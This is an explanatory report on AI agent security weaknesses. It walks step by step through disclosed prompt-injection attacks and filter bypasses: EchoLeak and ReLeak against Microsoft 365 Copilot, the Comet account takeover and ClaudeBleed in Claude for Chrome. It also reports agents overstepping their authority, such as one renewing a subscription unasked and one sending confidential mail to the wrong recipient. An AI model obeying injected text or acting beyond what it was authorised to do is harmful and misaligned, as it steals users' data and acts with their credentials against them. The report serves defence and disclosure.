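# Security weaknesses of AI agents in everyday use, and what developers' safety documents leave out

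## How agents work, how they are attacked, and which documents describe their risks

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools so it can act over several steps with limited human involvement. The tools are ordinary programs, such as a mail search, a calendar, a web browser or a command line. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the model's instructions, runs the tools, holds the permissions and asks the user for approval when an action needs it. Companies now sell agents that read email, browse the web, edit code and change business records.

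An agent's error can do more harm than a chatbot's bad answer because the agent has tools, and may use them to delete a file or send a document to a stranger. An operational security weakness is a flaw that lets routine use of an agent cause theft, unauthorised action or loss of data. Developers' safety documents treat such flaws unevenly. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which surveyed what the developers of 30 agents publish, found that frontier companies concentrate on existential and behavioural risks.

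### One task, step by step

Suppose a user types "summarise my inbox and book the meeting" into an assistant that can access a mailbox, a calendar and a folder of documents. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request, and a mail assistant works the same way with different tools.

The harness first builds a prompt, the text sent to the model. The prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, a list of available tools with descriptions, and the user's sentence, but no email yet. Codex gives every item in this first prompt a role label and ranks the items by label, with system first, then developer, user and assistant.

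The model then continues the prompt one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, producing either a message to the user or a tool call. A tool call is a short structured text that names a tool and its arguments. Here the model would probably call the mail search to find unread messages. It generates that call much as it generates a sentence, from the whole prompt. The harness runs the search, appends the results to the prompt and queries the model again.

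Now the prompt contains the messages, most of which other people wrote. The model makes further calls to open a message that proposes a meeting, check the calendar, and create the event. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of a tool call. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls, according to Bolin. Because the harness sends the accumulated history each time it calls the model, an email the agent read at the second step is normally still in the prompt at the twentieth.

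The model has no account with the mail provider. When the harness runs a call, it presents a credential, typically a token that the user granted when connecting the mailbox. The mail server checks that the token is valid and carries out the request. It cannot distinguish a search that the user wanted from one that a stranger's email provoked. An agent that mistakes hostile text for instructions therefore carries out the attacker's commands with the user's authority, as *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) explains.

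Access and authorisation can come apart even without an attacker. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, gives the example of an agent that processes invoices, notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that the work can go on. The vendor may be on the approved list and the sum within the limit, but nobody authorised the agent to sign a contract. OpenAI recommends credentials that expire quickly and cover one task and one resource, and recommends keeping them out of the text that the model sees. How far a harness contains its tools varies. Codex runs its own command-line tool in a sandbox, an isolated area with limited access to files and network, but tools from outside tool servers have to enforce their own limits. (A tool server is a program that offers an agent tools over a standard such as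 the Model Context Protocol, or MCP.)

### Why a model has no firm line between instructions and data

Mixing commands with data is an old fault in computing. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares language models' weakness to buffer overflows, where an overlong piece of data turns into computer commands, and to SQL injection, where an attacker enters database commands in a field meant for data such as a name. Engineers solved SQL injection with parameterised queries, which define the command separately from the values so that the database never interprets a value as a command.

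Language models have no equivalent of that fix. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can train a model to favour some parts of the text or mark other parts as data, but the underlying technology has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully solve the problem.

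Role labels tell the model which text came from the user and which from a tool. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), labels and delimiters are good engineering practice but create no hard security boundary. To find out why, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in different role labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from the model's internal activations. Since only the label varied, the classifier could learn nothing else. They then applied it to text written in the style of a user's request but labelled as tool output. Style outweighed the label, and the classifier assigned the text a probability of 76 to 88 percent of being the user's.

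The same classifier predicted which attacks would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, the success rate rose from 2 percent when the hostile command registered least as user text to 70 percent when it registered most. The classifier work covers four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so it is not known whether the largest commercial models share the defect to the same degree. The results offer a plausible reason why a mail assistant might act on a sentence in an email even when the text is correctly labeled.

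Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the model, like the customer in Schneier's example who got a car dealership's chatbot to sell a car for $1. In indirect injection, the text is in content that the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a document. The victim is the user, who may only have asked for a summary. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening system to approve it. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", would rather call most direct attacks jailbreaking, because developers who think injection means coaxing a chatbot into saying something embarrassing tend to dismiss it as the model vendor's problem (*The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, 2025).

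How often attacks succeed depends heavily on who is attacking and how successes are counted. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models. Some attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

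Newer models do much better against old attacks. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind study, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) note that attacks carried over from that competition succeed less than 1 percent of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then tried an automated attacker that revises its text after each failure. Given up to 320 tries on each of 100 scenarios, it succeeded in 34 against Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model tested, and in 99 against each of three leading open-weight models.

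The 34 percent is the share of scenarios broken after many tries, so it isn't comparable with the competition's figures, which count single attempts. It also isn't the failure rate of a Google product, because the researchers switched off the defences that Google places outside the model. They deliberately gave the attacker harmless goals, such as making a tutoring assistant log a health reading, which lack the cues that would make a request to forward passwords look suspicious. Somebody attacking a real mailbox would also rarely get hundreds of tries with feedback on each. The experiment does show that a good score against known attacks is weak evidence of resistance to an attacker who adapts.

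### The confused deputy and least privilege

Security engineers call a privileged program a confused deputy when an outsider tricks it into misusing its authority. The inbox agent fits this description closely because the stranger who writes the email cannot open the user's documents, but the agent can, and the stranger's text reaches the agent. David C argues that a classical confused deputy can be fixed but a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers should focus on limiting what a confused agent can do.

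He passes on a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent reading mail from strangers would then have only the tools you would give a stranger. Applied strictly, the rule would prevent the agent from doing the inbox task, because it has to read an outsider's message to learn the meeting time and write to the calendar to book it. One way around this is to have a step with no privileges read the email and return a date and time, and a second step create the event without ever seeing the email's wording. CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, generalises this idea. It turns the user's request into a small program and tracks where each piece of data came from, so that text from an email cannot change what the program does.

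Least privilege is the older and broader rule that a program gets only the access its task needs. For the inbox task, that would mean permission to read recent mail and add calendar entries, but not to delete messages or open the document folder. Díaz and colleagues argue that an agent's permissions should also change with the user's current request, so that it cannot delete files, for example, while the user is asking for help with creative writing. Google's *Focus on Agents*, a map of agent risks and controls, treats least privilege as an upper bound, within which permissions adapt to the query. These limits can make agents less convenient, since people value them for recurring chores and an agent that must ask for its permissions again every morning is less useful.

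Limiting an agent's privileges reduces what an injection can achieve, though it does not prevent the injection itself. It also limits the damage from mistakes. Díaz and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to email Mike about a project. The agent picks the wrong Mike and sends confidential material outside the company, with no attacker involved.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" deals specifically with data theft. An agent becomes dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. The last step of the theft, moving private data to a place an attacker can read, is called exfiltration.

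The inbox assistant has all three. An attacker sends an email containing text addressed to the assistant, which tells it to find a confidential document and pass the contents on. The user asks for a summary, the email enters the prompt, the agent opens the document with the user's credential, and a later tool call carries the contents away. The user may see nothing but a normal summary. Removing any one of the three conditions stops this theft, though at different costs:

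| What the designer removes | How, in the inbox task | What happens to the theft | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | The agent sees only the meeting thread, with no document folder or older mail | The agent has nothing confidential to take | Most of the summary |
| Untrusted content | The agent reads mail from approved senders only | The hostile email never enters the prompt | Meeting requests from new contacts |
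| A way to send data out | The agent shows the summary on screen and drafts the invitation, and the user sends it | The agent may open the document but cannot deliver it | One click, and live web access |

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, considers a similar email case and proposes looser restrictions, such as allowing outbound mail only to approved recipients. Each has gaps. For instance, an approved sender may forward a hostile attachment, and an approved recipient's account may have been stolen.

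The outbound path is usually the easiest to block. In the June 2025 post, Willison listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft, and vendors had mostly fixed them by blocking that path. But finding every outbound path is hard. A calendar invitation to an outside guest can carry text out, and so can the address of an image that loads automatically on the user's screen. In July 2026, Willison described how the researcher Ayush Paul got personal details out of Anthropic's Claude through its web-reading tool. The tool could not visit addresses that the model had composed, but it could follow links on pages it had already fetched. Paul's site offered links for each letter, and the sequence of visits spelled out the user's name. Anthropic has since removed the tool's ability to follow such links.

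OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page describes a setting built on the same principle. It restricts web browsing to cached pages and disables agent mode, among other features, to limit outbound requests. OpenAI states that injected text can still reach the model and distort its answers. Willison (2026) welcomed the feature because its restrictions do not depend on a model's judgement, but he inferred from it that ChatGPT's default settings do not give robust protection against a determined attacker.

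Willison holds that cutting off one of the three is the only reliable defence. Anthropic has evidence against this. In tests it commissioned from an outside firm and published in August 2026, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its coding agent in a mode where software screens the agent's actions. Willison would like to believe the problem is solved but wants independent confirmation. The tests used a fixed set of 72 scenarios, so his caution seems right given what an adaptive attacker did to Gemini 4 Argon. The trifecta also leaves out harms other than theft. For example, an agent with permission to delete mail can do harm on a stranger's instructions without sending anything out.

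### Three kinds of risk

Catastrophic risk concerns very large-scale harm, as when a model gives a user effective help with a biological weapon. The user is the wrongdoer, and evaluators assess what the model can do. Behavioural risk concerns the model's own tendencies, as when it deceives its developer about what it did during a test. Operational security risk concerns ordinary use in a hostile environment, and the standard example is an email that gets an agent to leak a file. A model that cannot help with a weapon and has never deceived anyone can still leak the file, so good results on the first two kinds of risk do not show that it is secure against such attacks.

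The Frontier Model Forum separates agent security from criminals' use of agents to mount cyberattacks, which developers usually assess as a dangerous capability, but the two overlap. Kurakin and colleagues compared only five attacking models, and found that the one with by far the highest score on a separate test of software exploitation was also the best at writing injections. The relationship is weak among the other four, but if it holds up, progress in offensive capability will make everyday agents harder to protect.

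The wrong-Mike email is an example of both behavioural and operational risk. Google counts it as an accidental "rogue action" and notes that some people call such accidents misalignment, which is safety researchers' term for a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Mistaken, deceptive and hijacked agents all look the same to the mail server, because in each case it receives a valid credential and a message to the wrong address. The remedies therefore overlap. OpenAI's enterprise guide calls for authorisation controls that hold whether an agent is mistaken or misaligned.

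### Where a developer may report a risk

Five types of document are relevant to whether a developer has disclosed a weakness. They differ in author, reader and date, and a flaw missing from one may appear in another.

| Document | Author | Main audience | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The model's developer | Researchers, regulators, journalists, business customers | At the release of a model or product, sometimes with later additions |
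| Safety framework | The developer's leadership and policy staff | Governments, the public, the company's own staff | Ahead of the models it governs, with occasional revisions |
| Product documentation | Product and support teams | Users and administrators | Continuous |
| Security advisory | The maker of the affected product, often with the researcher who found the flaw | Administrators and security teams | After a discovery, usually once a fix exists |
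| Compliance certificate | An independent auditor, at the company's expense | Corporate buyers | After an audit, with periodic renewal |

A system card reports the tests, risks and safeguards of a model or product, though some developers publish this material under another name. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, covers indirect prompt injection and describes the security firm Gray Swan's public competition on the subject. Reports published at release therefore sometimes cover operational security, but they cannot cover flaws discovered later, such as one found in a mail connector three months after release.

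A safety framework is a policy that sets danger thresholds for a company's models and states which safeguards each threshold requires. Reporting test results is not its main purpose. Product documentation is closest to daily use and can include frank descriptions of what a safeguard fails to stop, as the Lockdown Mode page does. But a help page normally shows only its current text, so it is a poor record of what a developer had admitted earlier. OpenAI's enterprise guide is similar to product documentation because it advises customers on how to configure agents, but it has a fixed date and a narrower readership.

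A security advisory is the most specific of the five. It describes one flaw in one product, the affected versions and the fix, and may include a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. A compliance certificate is the most general. To certify a company under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, an auditor examines how the organisation handles risk, access and incidents. The certificate does not by itself mean that anyone has tested how the company's agent responds to a hostile email.

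## A workplace assistant: the email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak files

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and the Office programs. It answers employees' questions using work material they can access, such as their email, documents, SharePoint sites and Teams chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security firm Aim Security, told Microsoft that an outsider could extract some of this material by sending an employee a single email. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the attack worked.

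"Zero-click" means that the victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. The attack begins only when an employee asks Copilot a question and Copilot retrieves the email while looking for an answer. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, a blog post on Ravia's report, Willison regards the attack as an extended variant of earlier thefts and another case of the lethal trifecta. Ravia argues that it is new because earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a hostile page or could take only very limited data.

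### From the inbox to the attacker's server

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Before the model answers a question, software searches the user's work data for related passages and adds them to the prompt. The search covers emails from strangers as well as internal files. Spam and malware filters were unlikely to catch the EchoLeak email because it was plain text with no attachment.

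The attacker wants Copilot to retrieve the email even when the employee asks about something unrelated. Many RAG systems turn each passage into a point in a mathematical space, where passages on similar subjects lie close together, and return the passages whose points are nearest to the question's. A short email occupies one point, so the system will return it for few questions. Aim Labs wrote a long email that the system would split into pieces. Each piece had a heading on a different office topic, such as onboarding or leave of absence, with the same instructions underneath. Ravia did not know how Copilot's search worked and gives no success rate, but he reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

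No defence at this stage separated a stranger's text from internal files. In *EchoLeak*, an academic case study based on public information, Reddy and Gujral (2025) treat this as a violation of least privilege. Ravia calls it an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source lead the model to use trusted data without the user's consent.

Microsoft had a filter, the XPIA classifier, that was supposed to catch hostile instructions before they reached the model. (XPIA is short for cross-prompt injection attack, Microsoft's term for indirect injection.) Aim Labs got past it by wording the instructions as a request to the employee, with no mention of AI or Copilot. Ravia thinks such text is hard but not impossible to detect, and says that developers lack good collections of real injections to train a classifier on. A filter strict enough to block this email would probably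 also block many honest ones, since people at work constantly email each other requests for information.

Once past the filter, the instructions told the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its prompt and write it into a web address in its answer. A request for this address would deliver the information to the attacker, because a website's owner can log every address that visitors request. The attacker could get only what was then in the model's context, which included the conversation so far, the retrieved files and messages, and details such as the user's name. An employee's question about a planned merger would expose different documents from a question about holidays.

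Copilot had a filter that was supposed to remove links to outside sites from its answers. Markdown, the notation the model uses to format text, allows several ways of writing a link. The filter caught the usual form, which puts the address directly after the link's text, but missed a form that puts the address on a separate line. This gave Aim Labs a working attack, though the victim still had to click the link.

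The researchers removed the need for a click by having Copilot write an image instead. Browsers fetch images automatically when they display a page, and the filter also missed image addresses written in the alternative form. The next defence, the content security policy on Copilot's web page, stopped them for a while. This policy lists the domains from which the browser may load images, and the attacker's server was not on it.

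The list did include many Microsoft domains, so Aim Labs looked for a service on one of them that would fetch an outside address on request. A SharePoint service did so, but only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams service did so without an invitation. The policy could control which servers the browser contacted, but not what those servers did next. It therefore allowed the browser to request the image from Teams, which then requested it from the attacker's server, passing on the stolen data in the address.

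Copilot can also name the sources behind an answer, which might have alerted the employee. But the email asked its recipient never to mention it, and Copilot did not name it as a source. Reddy and Gujral write that the employee would have noticed at most what looked like a broken link or image.

### Severity, dates and evidence of exploitation

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5 (high). GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public copy of the catalogue record, contains both calculations. Microsoft and NVD agreed that an attacker could work remotely, needed no account and could expose highly confidential data. Microsoft's score is higher because Microsoft, unlike NVD, judged that the harm reached beyond the flawed component and that an attacker might alter some data as well as read it.

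Microsoft reserved the CVE number on 9 April 2025 and, according to Reddy and Gujral, deployed the full repair in May, roughly four months after it learned of the flaw. It published its advisory on 11 June, the day Aim Labs made its findings public.

Nobody has reported a real theft by this route. Microsoft's advisory lists the flaw as not exploited, and Ravia says Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also entered "none" under exploitation three days after publication, though it may have had only the public reports to go on. Customers would have struggled to check, because their network logs would have shown a browser contacting Teams, which is normal in many offices. Microsoft was in the best position to look because it ran both Copilot and Teams, but its advisory answers "No" on exploitation without giving further detail.

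This difficulty is not specific to Microsoft. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email with visually hidden instructions made the agent search the inbox and visit a web address that contained what it found. That request came from the service's own servers, so it might not appear in the user's browser or the employer's monitoring. Researchers reported ShadowLeak in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August. There is no evidence of victims. However, a lack of reported thefts is weaker evidence of safety for assistants that run on a vendor's servers than for software that customers run and monitor themselves.

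### A repair with nothing to install

Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft could fix the flaw for every customer at once, without waiting for administrators to install an update. According to the advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, Microsoft has fully mitigated the flaw, users don't need to do anything, and the entry exists to provide transparency.

When customers patch installed software, they also learn that it had a problem. They can see which versions were affected, check which one they were running and work out how long they were exposed. The EchoLeak record has no version numbers. Its one-sentence description is that command injection in Copilot lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. There is nothing in it about emails, retrieval or images. Customers had to read Aim Labs' report or the press coverage of it to learn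 that the danger came from external email.

Public information about the repair is also limited. Reddy and Gujral cite reports that Microsoft began removing links written in an alternative form and embedded images from incoming external content, and added options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications. They did not test the repaired product.

There is a reasonable case for staying silent until the fix was ready. To Ravia's knowledge, no administrator setting or user behaviour could have prevented the attack. An early warning would have left customers to choose between accepting the risk and giving up Copilot, and would have shown attackers where to look. This does not justify a vague advisory after the fix. A hostile email stays in the mailbox unless somebody deletes it, so customers who knew the main features of such emails could have searched for past attempts.

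Microsoft has published similar notices since. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists another Copilot disclosure flaw, from October 2025, again with a score of 9.3 and a one-sentence description. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* states that customers don't need to take any action. Customers can't easily tell from notices like these whether two flaws share a cause, which they would need to know to judge whether the product is getting safer.

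### What Microsoft said about the risk before and after

Microsoft warned developers about this type of attack before EchoLeak became public. In a post of 28 April, Microsoft (2025) explained that a tool might change after a user had approved it and then exfiltrate data. It recommended Prompt Shields, its product for detecting injections, and controls on which software packages a company allows. The post was about MCP tools, not the risk to Copilot customers from incoming mail. Microsoft had by then known about EchoLeak for about three months.

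Microsoft (2025) was much more direct in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, published in July, a month after the disclosure. Microsoft acknowledges there that an attacker's text could lead to theft of a user's data or to unintended actions with the user's credentials. The post describes several layers of defence, including techniques that mark untrusted text for the model, detection tools, requests for user consent, and "deterministic blocking of known data exfiltration methods", in which ordinary software applies a fixed rule. This approach is sensible, but a rule against known methods does not stop a method that nobody has found yet.

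### ReLeak: new ways out of the same product

On 3 December 2026, the same research team, by then part of the security company Cato Networks, announced three more zero-click attack chains against Copilot (Simonovich, 2026, *ReLeak*). Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the team used AI agents to generate and test the malicious prompts. Each attack again began with an email that Copilot processed during a normal request, and Microsoft's XPIA protections again failed to stop it.

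However, the data left by different routes. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* describes yet another route, which the security firm Varonis had found earlier in the year. SearchLeak started with a link instead of an email, so the victim had to click once.

| Flaw | What carried the data | What sent it outside | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
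| EchoLeak | The address of an image in Copilot's answer | A Teams service | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | The address of an image that loaded while the answer was still appearing | Bing's image search | 2026 |
| ReLeak, images | The address of an image in Copilot's answer | Bing | 15 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, documents | A link inside a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file that Copilot created | Microsoft's background processing of files | 11 November 2026 |
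| ReLeak, code | A program that Copilot ran | The sandbox for running code | 17 September 2026 |

The repair of EchoLeak evidently closed one path but left the class of flaw in place. In 2023, a researcher showed that Microsoft's Bing Chat could leak data through images. According to Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, Microsoft's fix included a policy that let images load from only a few trusted domains, several of them Bing's own. Bing was also on the list of permitted image sources that Ravia found in Copilot in 2025, and in 2026 it relayed stolen data in two separate attacks. One insecure service makes a whole list of trusted domains unsafe, and big companies run many services.

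The other two ReLeak chains depended on Copilot's ability to create files and run code. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* notes that the document route could send data out even after the conversation had ended. It also reports that Microsoft's documentation said the code sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic, but the researchers got around the block. That is arguably worse for a customer than no documentation, because an administrator may have relied on that statement when allowing the feature.

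The researchers reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026, and Microsoft fixed all three within four months. Cato knew of no affected customers. When Cato published, only the code flaw, with a severity score of 8.6, had a public CVE record, so customers relying on the CVE catalogue would have learned only of that one. The other two flaws had reserved CVE numbers but no published details, although Microsoft had already fixed both.

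Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection for AI systems, so it benefits from that conclusion. But the three routes worked independently, which is good evidence that Microsoft had been blocking individual routes faster than it was fixing the underlying problem.

Blocking the routes by which data can leave is still worthwhile if the designer covers all of them. In *MATRA*, Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) analyse a hostile customer email sent to OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. If the designer only cuts off network access from the sandbox where the agent runs commands, the risk of a data leak stays "very high", because the agent can still send messages from outside the sandbox and the user's chat app loads images automatically. The rating falls to "moderate" only when the designer also restricts email recipients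 and removes suspicious addresses from the agent's output. These ratings are expert judgements, not measured attack rates. The likelihood of the injection itself stays high under all of these measures, because the agent's job is to read customers' emails.

Reddy and Gujral suggest going further and keeping outside email out of answers to internal questions unless the user asks for it. They argue that this design would stop EchoLeak, but their table of defences, which is theoretical, rates the measure as failing against the automatic leak. An employee who asked where a project stood would also get an answer that ignored the client's latest emails.

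## Browser agents: web pages that gave orders to Perplexity Comet and Claude for Chrome

Browser agents read pages, follow links, click buttons and fill in forms. Comet, from the AI search company Perplexity, is a complete browser with an assistant built in. Claude for Chrome, which Anthropic now calls Claude in Chrome, is an extension, a small program that users add to Google's Chrome browser. Both normally work in a browser where the user is already logged in to email, shops and office software. In EchoLeak, researchers had to search Microsoft's own services for one that would carry data out of Copilot. An attacker who misleads a browser agent rarely has that problem, because the agent can type into almost any web form its user can reach.

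### Why the separation between websites stops protecting the user

When someone logs in to a website, the site usually stores a small file, called a cookie, in the browser. The browser sends the cookie back with each later request, so the user doesn't have to enter the password again. The same-origin policy stops a script from one origin (the combination of protocol, domain and port that a page came from) from reading another origin's data, unless the other site allows it through cross-origin resource sharing (CORS). For example, if a person has Gmail open in one tab and an unfamiliar blog in the next, the policy stops the blog's code from reading the mail.

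These rules restrict scripts but not the user, who can read a code in Gmail and type it into the blog's comment box. A browser agent acts in the user's place. It opens Gmail with the user's cookie, and the text of the mail enters the model's prompt alongside whatever the agent read on the blog. When the agent then submits a comment containing the code, the browser doesn't block it, because both steps are ordinary user actions and no script has read across origins.

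In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib call both protections "effectively useless" once an assistant follows instructions from a hostile page. The same-origin policy still stops ordinary scripts, but an attacker who can steer the agent doesn't need a script.

### From a Reddit comment to the user's account

Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, a browser company that was building its own agent when it examined Comet. In the demonstration they published in August 2025, a user opens a Reddit post that has a comment from the attacker. The comment's instructions sit behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it. The user presses Comet's button for summarising the page. Comet passes part of the page to its model without distinguishing the page's text from the user's request, and the agent carries out the hidden instructions:

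1. It opens the user's Perplexity account page and reads the email address there.
2. It goes to Perplexity's login page under a slightly different form of the domain name. The browser treats this as a separate site where the user is not logged in, so the agent can request a one-time password by email.
3. It opens Gmail, where the user is logged in, and reads the one-time password.
4. It posts the email address and the password as a reply to the attacker's comment.

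The attacker reads the reply and can take over the Perplexity account. The user does nothing after asking for a summary. The attacker doesn't need to run a website, because a comment on a well-known site delivers the instructions and the reply returns the result.

A one-time password sent by email protects an account only if nobody but the owner can read that email. Here the agent could both request the password and read it. Many other services email login codes or password-reset links, so an agent that can open a mailbox may also be able to get into the owner's accounts on those services.

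### Perplexity's repairs

Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it two days later and put a first fix in place, but Brave retested the next day and found the fix incomplete. By 13 August the attack no longer seemed to work, and Brave published its findings a week later. Brave later updated the post to say that further testing had shown Perplexity still had not fully mitigated this kind of attack, and that it had reported the problem again.

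Perplexity's head of communications said the vulnerability was fixed, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Perplexity's statement and Brave's may be about different things, since a company can block one demonstration while variants still work. Later findings support Brave's broader claim. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (Chaikin and Sahib, October 2025) described a second way to inject instructions. Comet let users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it, and Brave hid instructions in an image as faint blue text on a yellow background. People could hardly see the text, but Comet extracted it and passed it to the model along with the user's question. Defences that clean up a page's text do not stop this attack, because the instructions are in an image.

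Brave found a related flaw in Fellou, another browser with a built-in agent. Fellou partly resisted instructions in hidden text but followed those in visible text, and the attack worked if a user simply asked it to open the attacker's page. Willison noted that Brave's post didn't make clear whether either company had fixed these flaws.

Other researchers found more ways to attack Comet's users that autumn. ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025) reports that hidden prompts could make Comet display phishing links, and that Perplexity raised its severity rating for the flaw after the first disclosure. *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* (Schneier, 2025) describes a test in which a hostile prompt told Comet to encode Gmail and calendar data before sending it to an outside server. The encoding disguised the data enough to get it past Perplexity's checks.

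### Claude for Chrome and the forged click

Researchers who attacked Claude for Chrome in 2026 started with the extension's ordinary code. The extension accepts messages from claude.ai, Anthropic's website, so that the site can open Claude's side panel and start a task. To verify a message, the extension checked which site it came from. But the site's address is weak evidence of who sent the message, because code from several parties can run on the same site.

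The security firm Koi found that the extension also trusted every subdomain of claude.ai. An outside supplier hosted CAPTCHAs on one of these subdomains, and an old version of the supplier's code had a flaw that let any website run a script there and send prompts to Claude. Anthropic blocked this attack in January 2026 with version 1.0.41 of the extension, according to BeyondMachines.

Other browser extensions can run scripts on claude.ai too. In April, LayerX, another security firm, exploited this flaw, now known as ClaudeBleed, by using an extension with no special permissions to send Claude prompts of the firm's choosing. The researchers got Claude to share a private Google Drive file with an outsider and to copy code from a private repository. In another test, Claude summarised the user's last five emails, sent the summary to an external address and deleted the sent message.

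Anthropic replied that it already knew of the problem and that a coming release would remove the part of the extension that accepted these messages. The 6 May release kept that part but added approval steps. LayerX found that the attack still worked when the user had chosen the "Act without asking" mode. The attack could also open a side panel that behaved as if the user had chosen that mode.

Anthropic then stopped outsiders from writing the prompt, so a script on claude.ai could only pick from nine fixed tasks stored in the extension. Findings published by Manifold Security in July showed that this restriction was not enough (The Hacker News, 2026). Three of the tasks are practice exercises, three operate DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow, and three read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. A user starts a task by clicking a button on claude.ai. Browsers record whether a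 click came from a person or a script, but the extension never checked that record, so a few lines of script could fake the click and open the panel with the chosen task loaded.

This requires the user to have installed a malicious extension that can run scripts on claude.ai. In the default mode, the user must also approve the task in a box in the panel. In "Act without asking" mode, the task runs silently. Manifold scored the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in "Act without asking" mode.

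The flaw matters when a malicious extension has access to claude.ai but not to Gmail, because the extension can use Claude to get into Gmail despite lacking Chrome's permission. An extension with permission to read every website can already read Gmail without Claude.

Manifold demonstrated a narrower harm than some coverage suggests. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) warns that Claude might send emails or manipulate documents. But the attacker could not write the prompt, and The Hacker News describes no step in which the attacker receives what Claude has read. LayerX had already found that a script on the page cannot see into Claude's side panel. The best-supported harm is therefore that Claude reads private material nobody asked it to read, or changes business records. TechRadar reports that one of the tasks modifies Salesforce sales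 leads. ClaudeBleed was worse because its attacker could write the prompt and tell Claude where to send the results.

Manifold reported the forged click on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day and then closed it, saying that the ClaudeBleed report already covered the underlying problem and "remains open pending a complete fix". It marked the internal ClaudeBleed report as resolved before 9 June. On 7 July Manifold compared version 1.0.80 with the version it had first examined, eight releases earlier, and found the relevant code identical. The Hacker News unpacked the extension and confirmed this. Anthropic had published no response by 14 July. It may have judged the remaining risk acceptable, given the approval box, but users could not have known that.

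Manifold also reported that the side panel starts with all permission checks off if its web address contains a certain setting. Anthropic closed this report as well, arguing that only the extension sets the value, for tasks the user has already told it to run unattended. The Hacker News agrees that an outsider had no direct way to set it. Still, attackers do look for such settings, as LayerX showed in May when it opened the side panel, and Manifold's proposed fix, always starting the panel in the asking mode, seems easy to implement.

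In *ThisBash Escape*, Weizman reported in November 2026 that a browser extension able to control claude.ai could run code on the user's computer through Claude Dispatch, a feature for sending work to Anthropic's desktop program. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman argues that other Claude features share its design.

### Approval prompts

Anthropic and Perplexity both ask users to confirm some actions. Claude for Chrome asks before publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data, according to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, the August 2025 announcement of a trial with 1,000 users. ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant* describes controls later added to Comet for actions such as logging in or completing a purchase.

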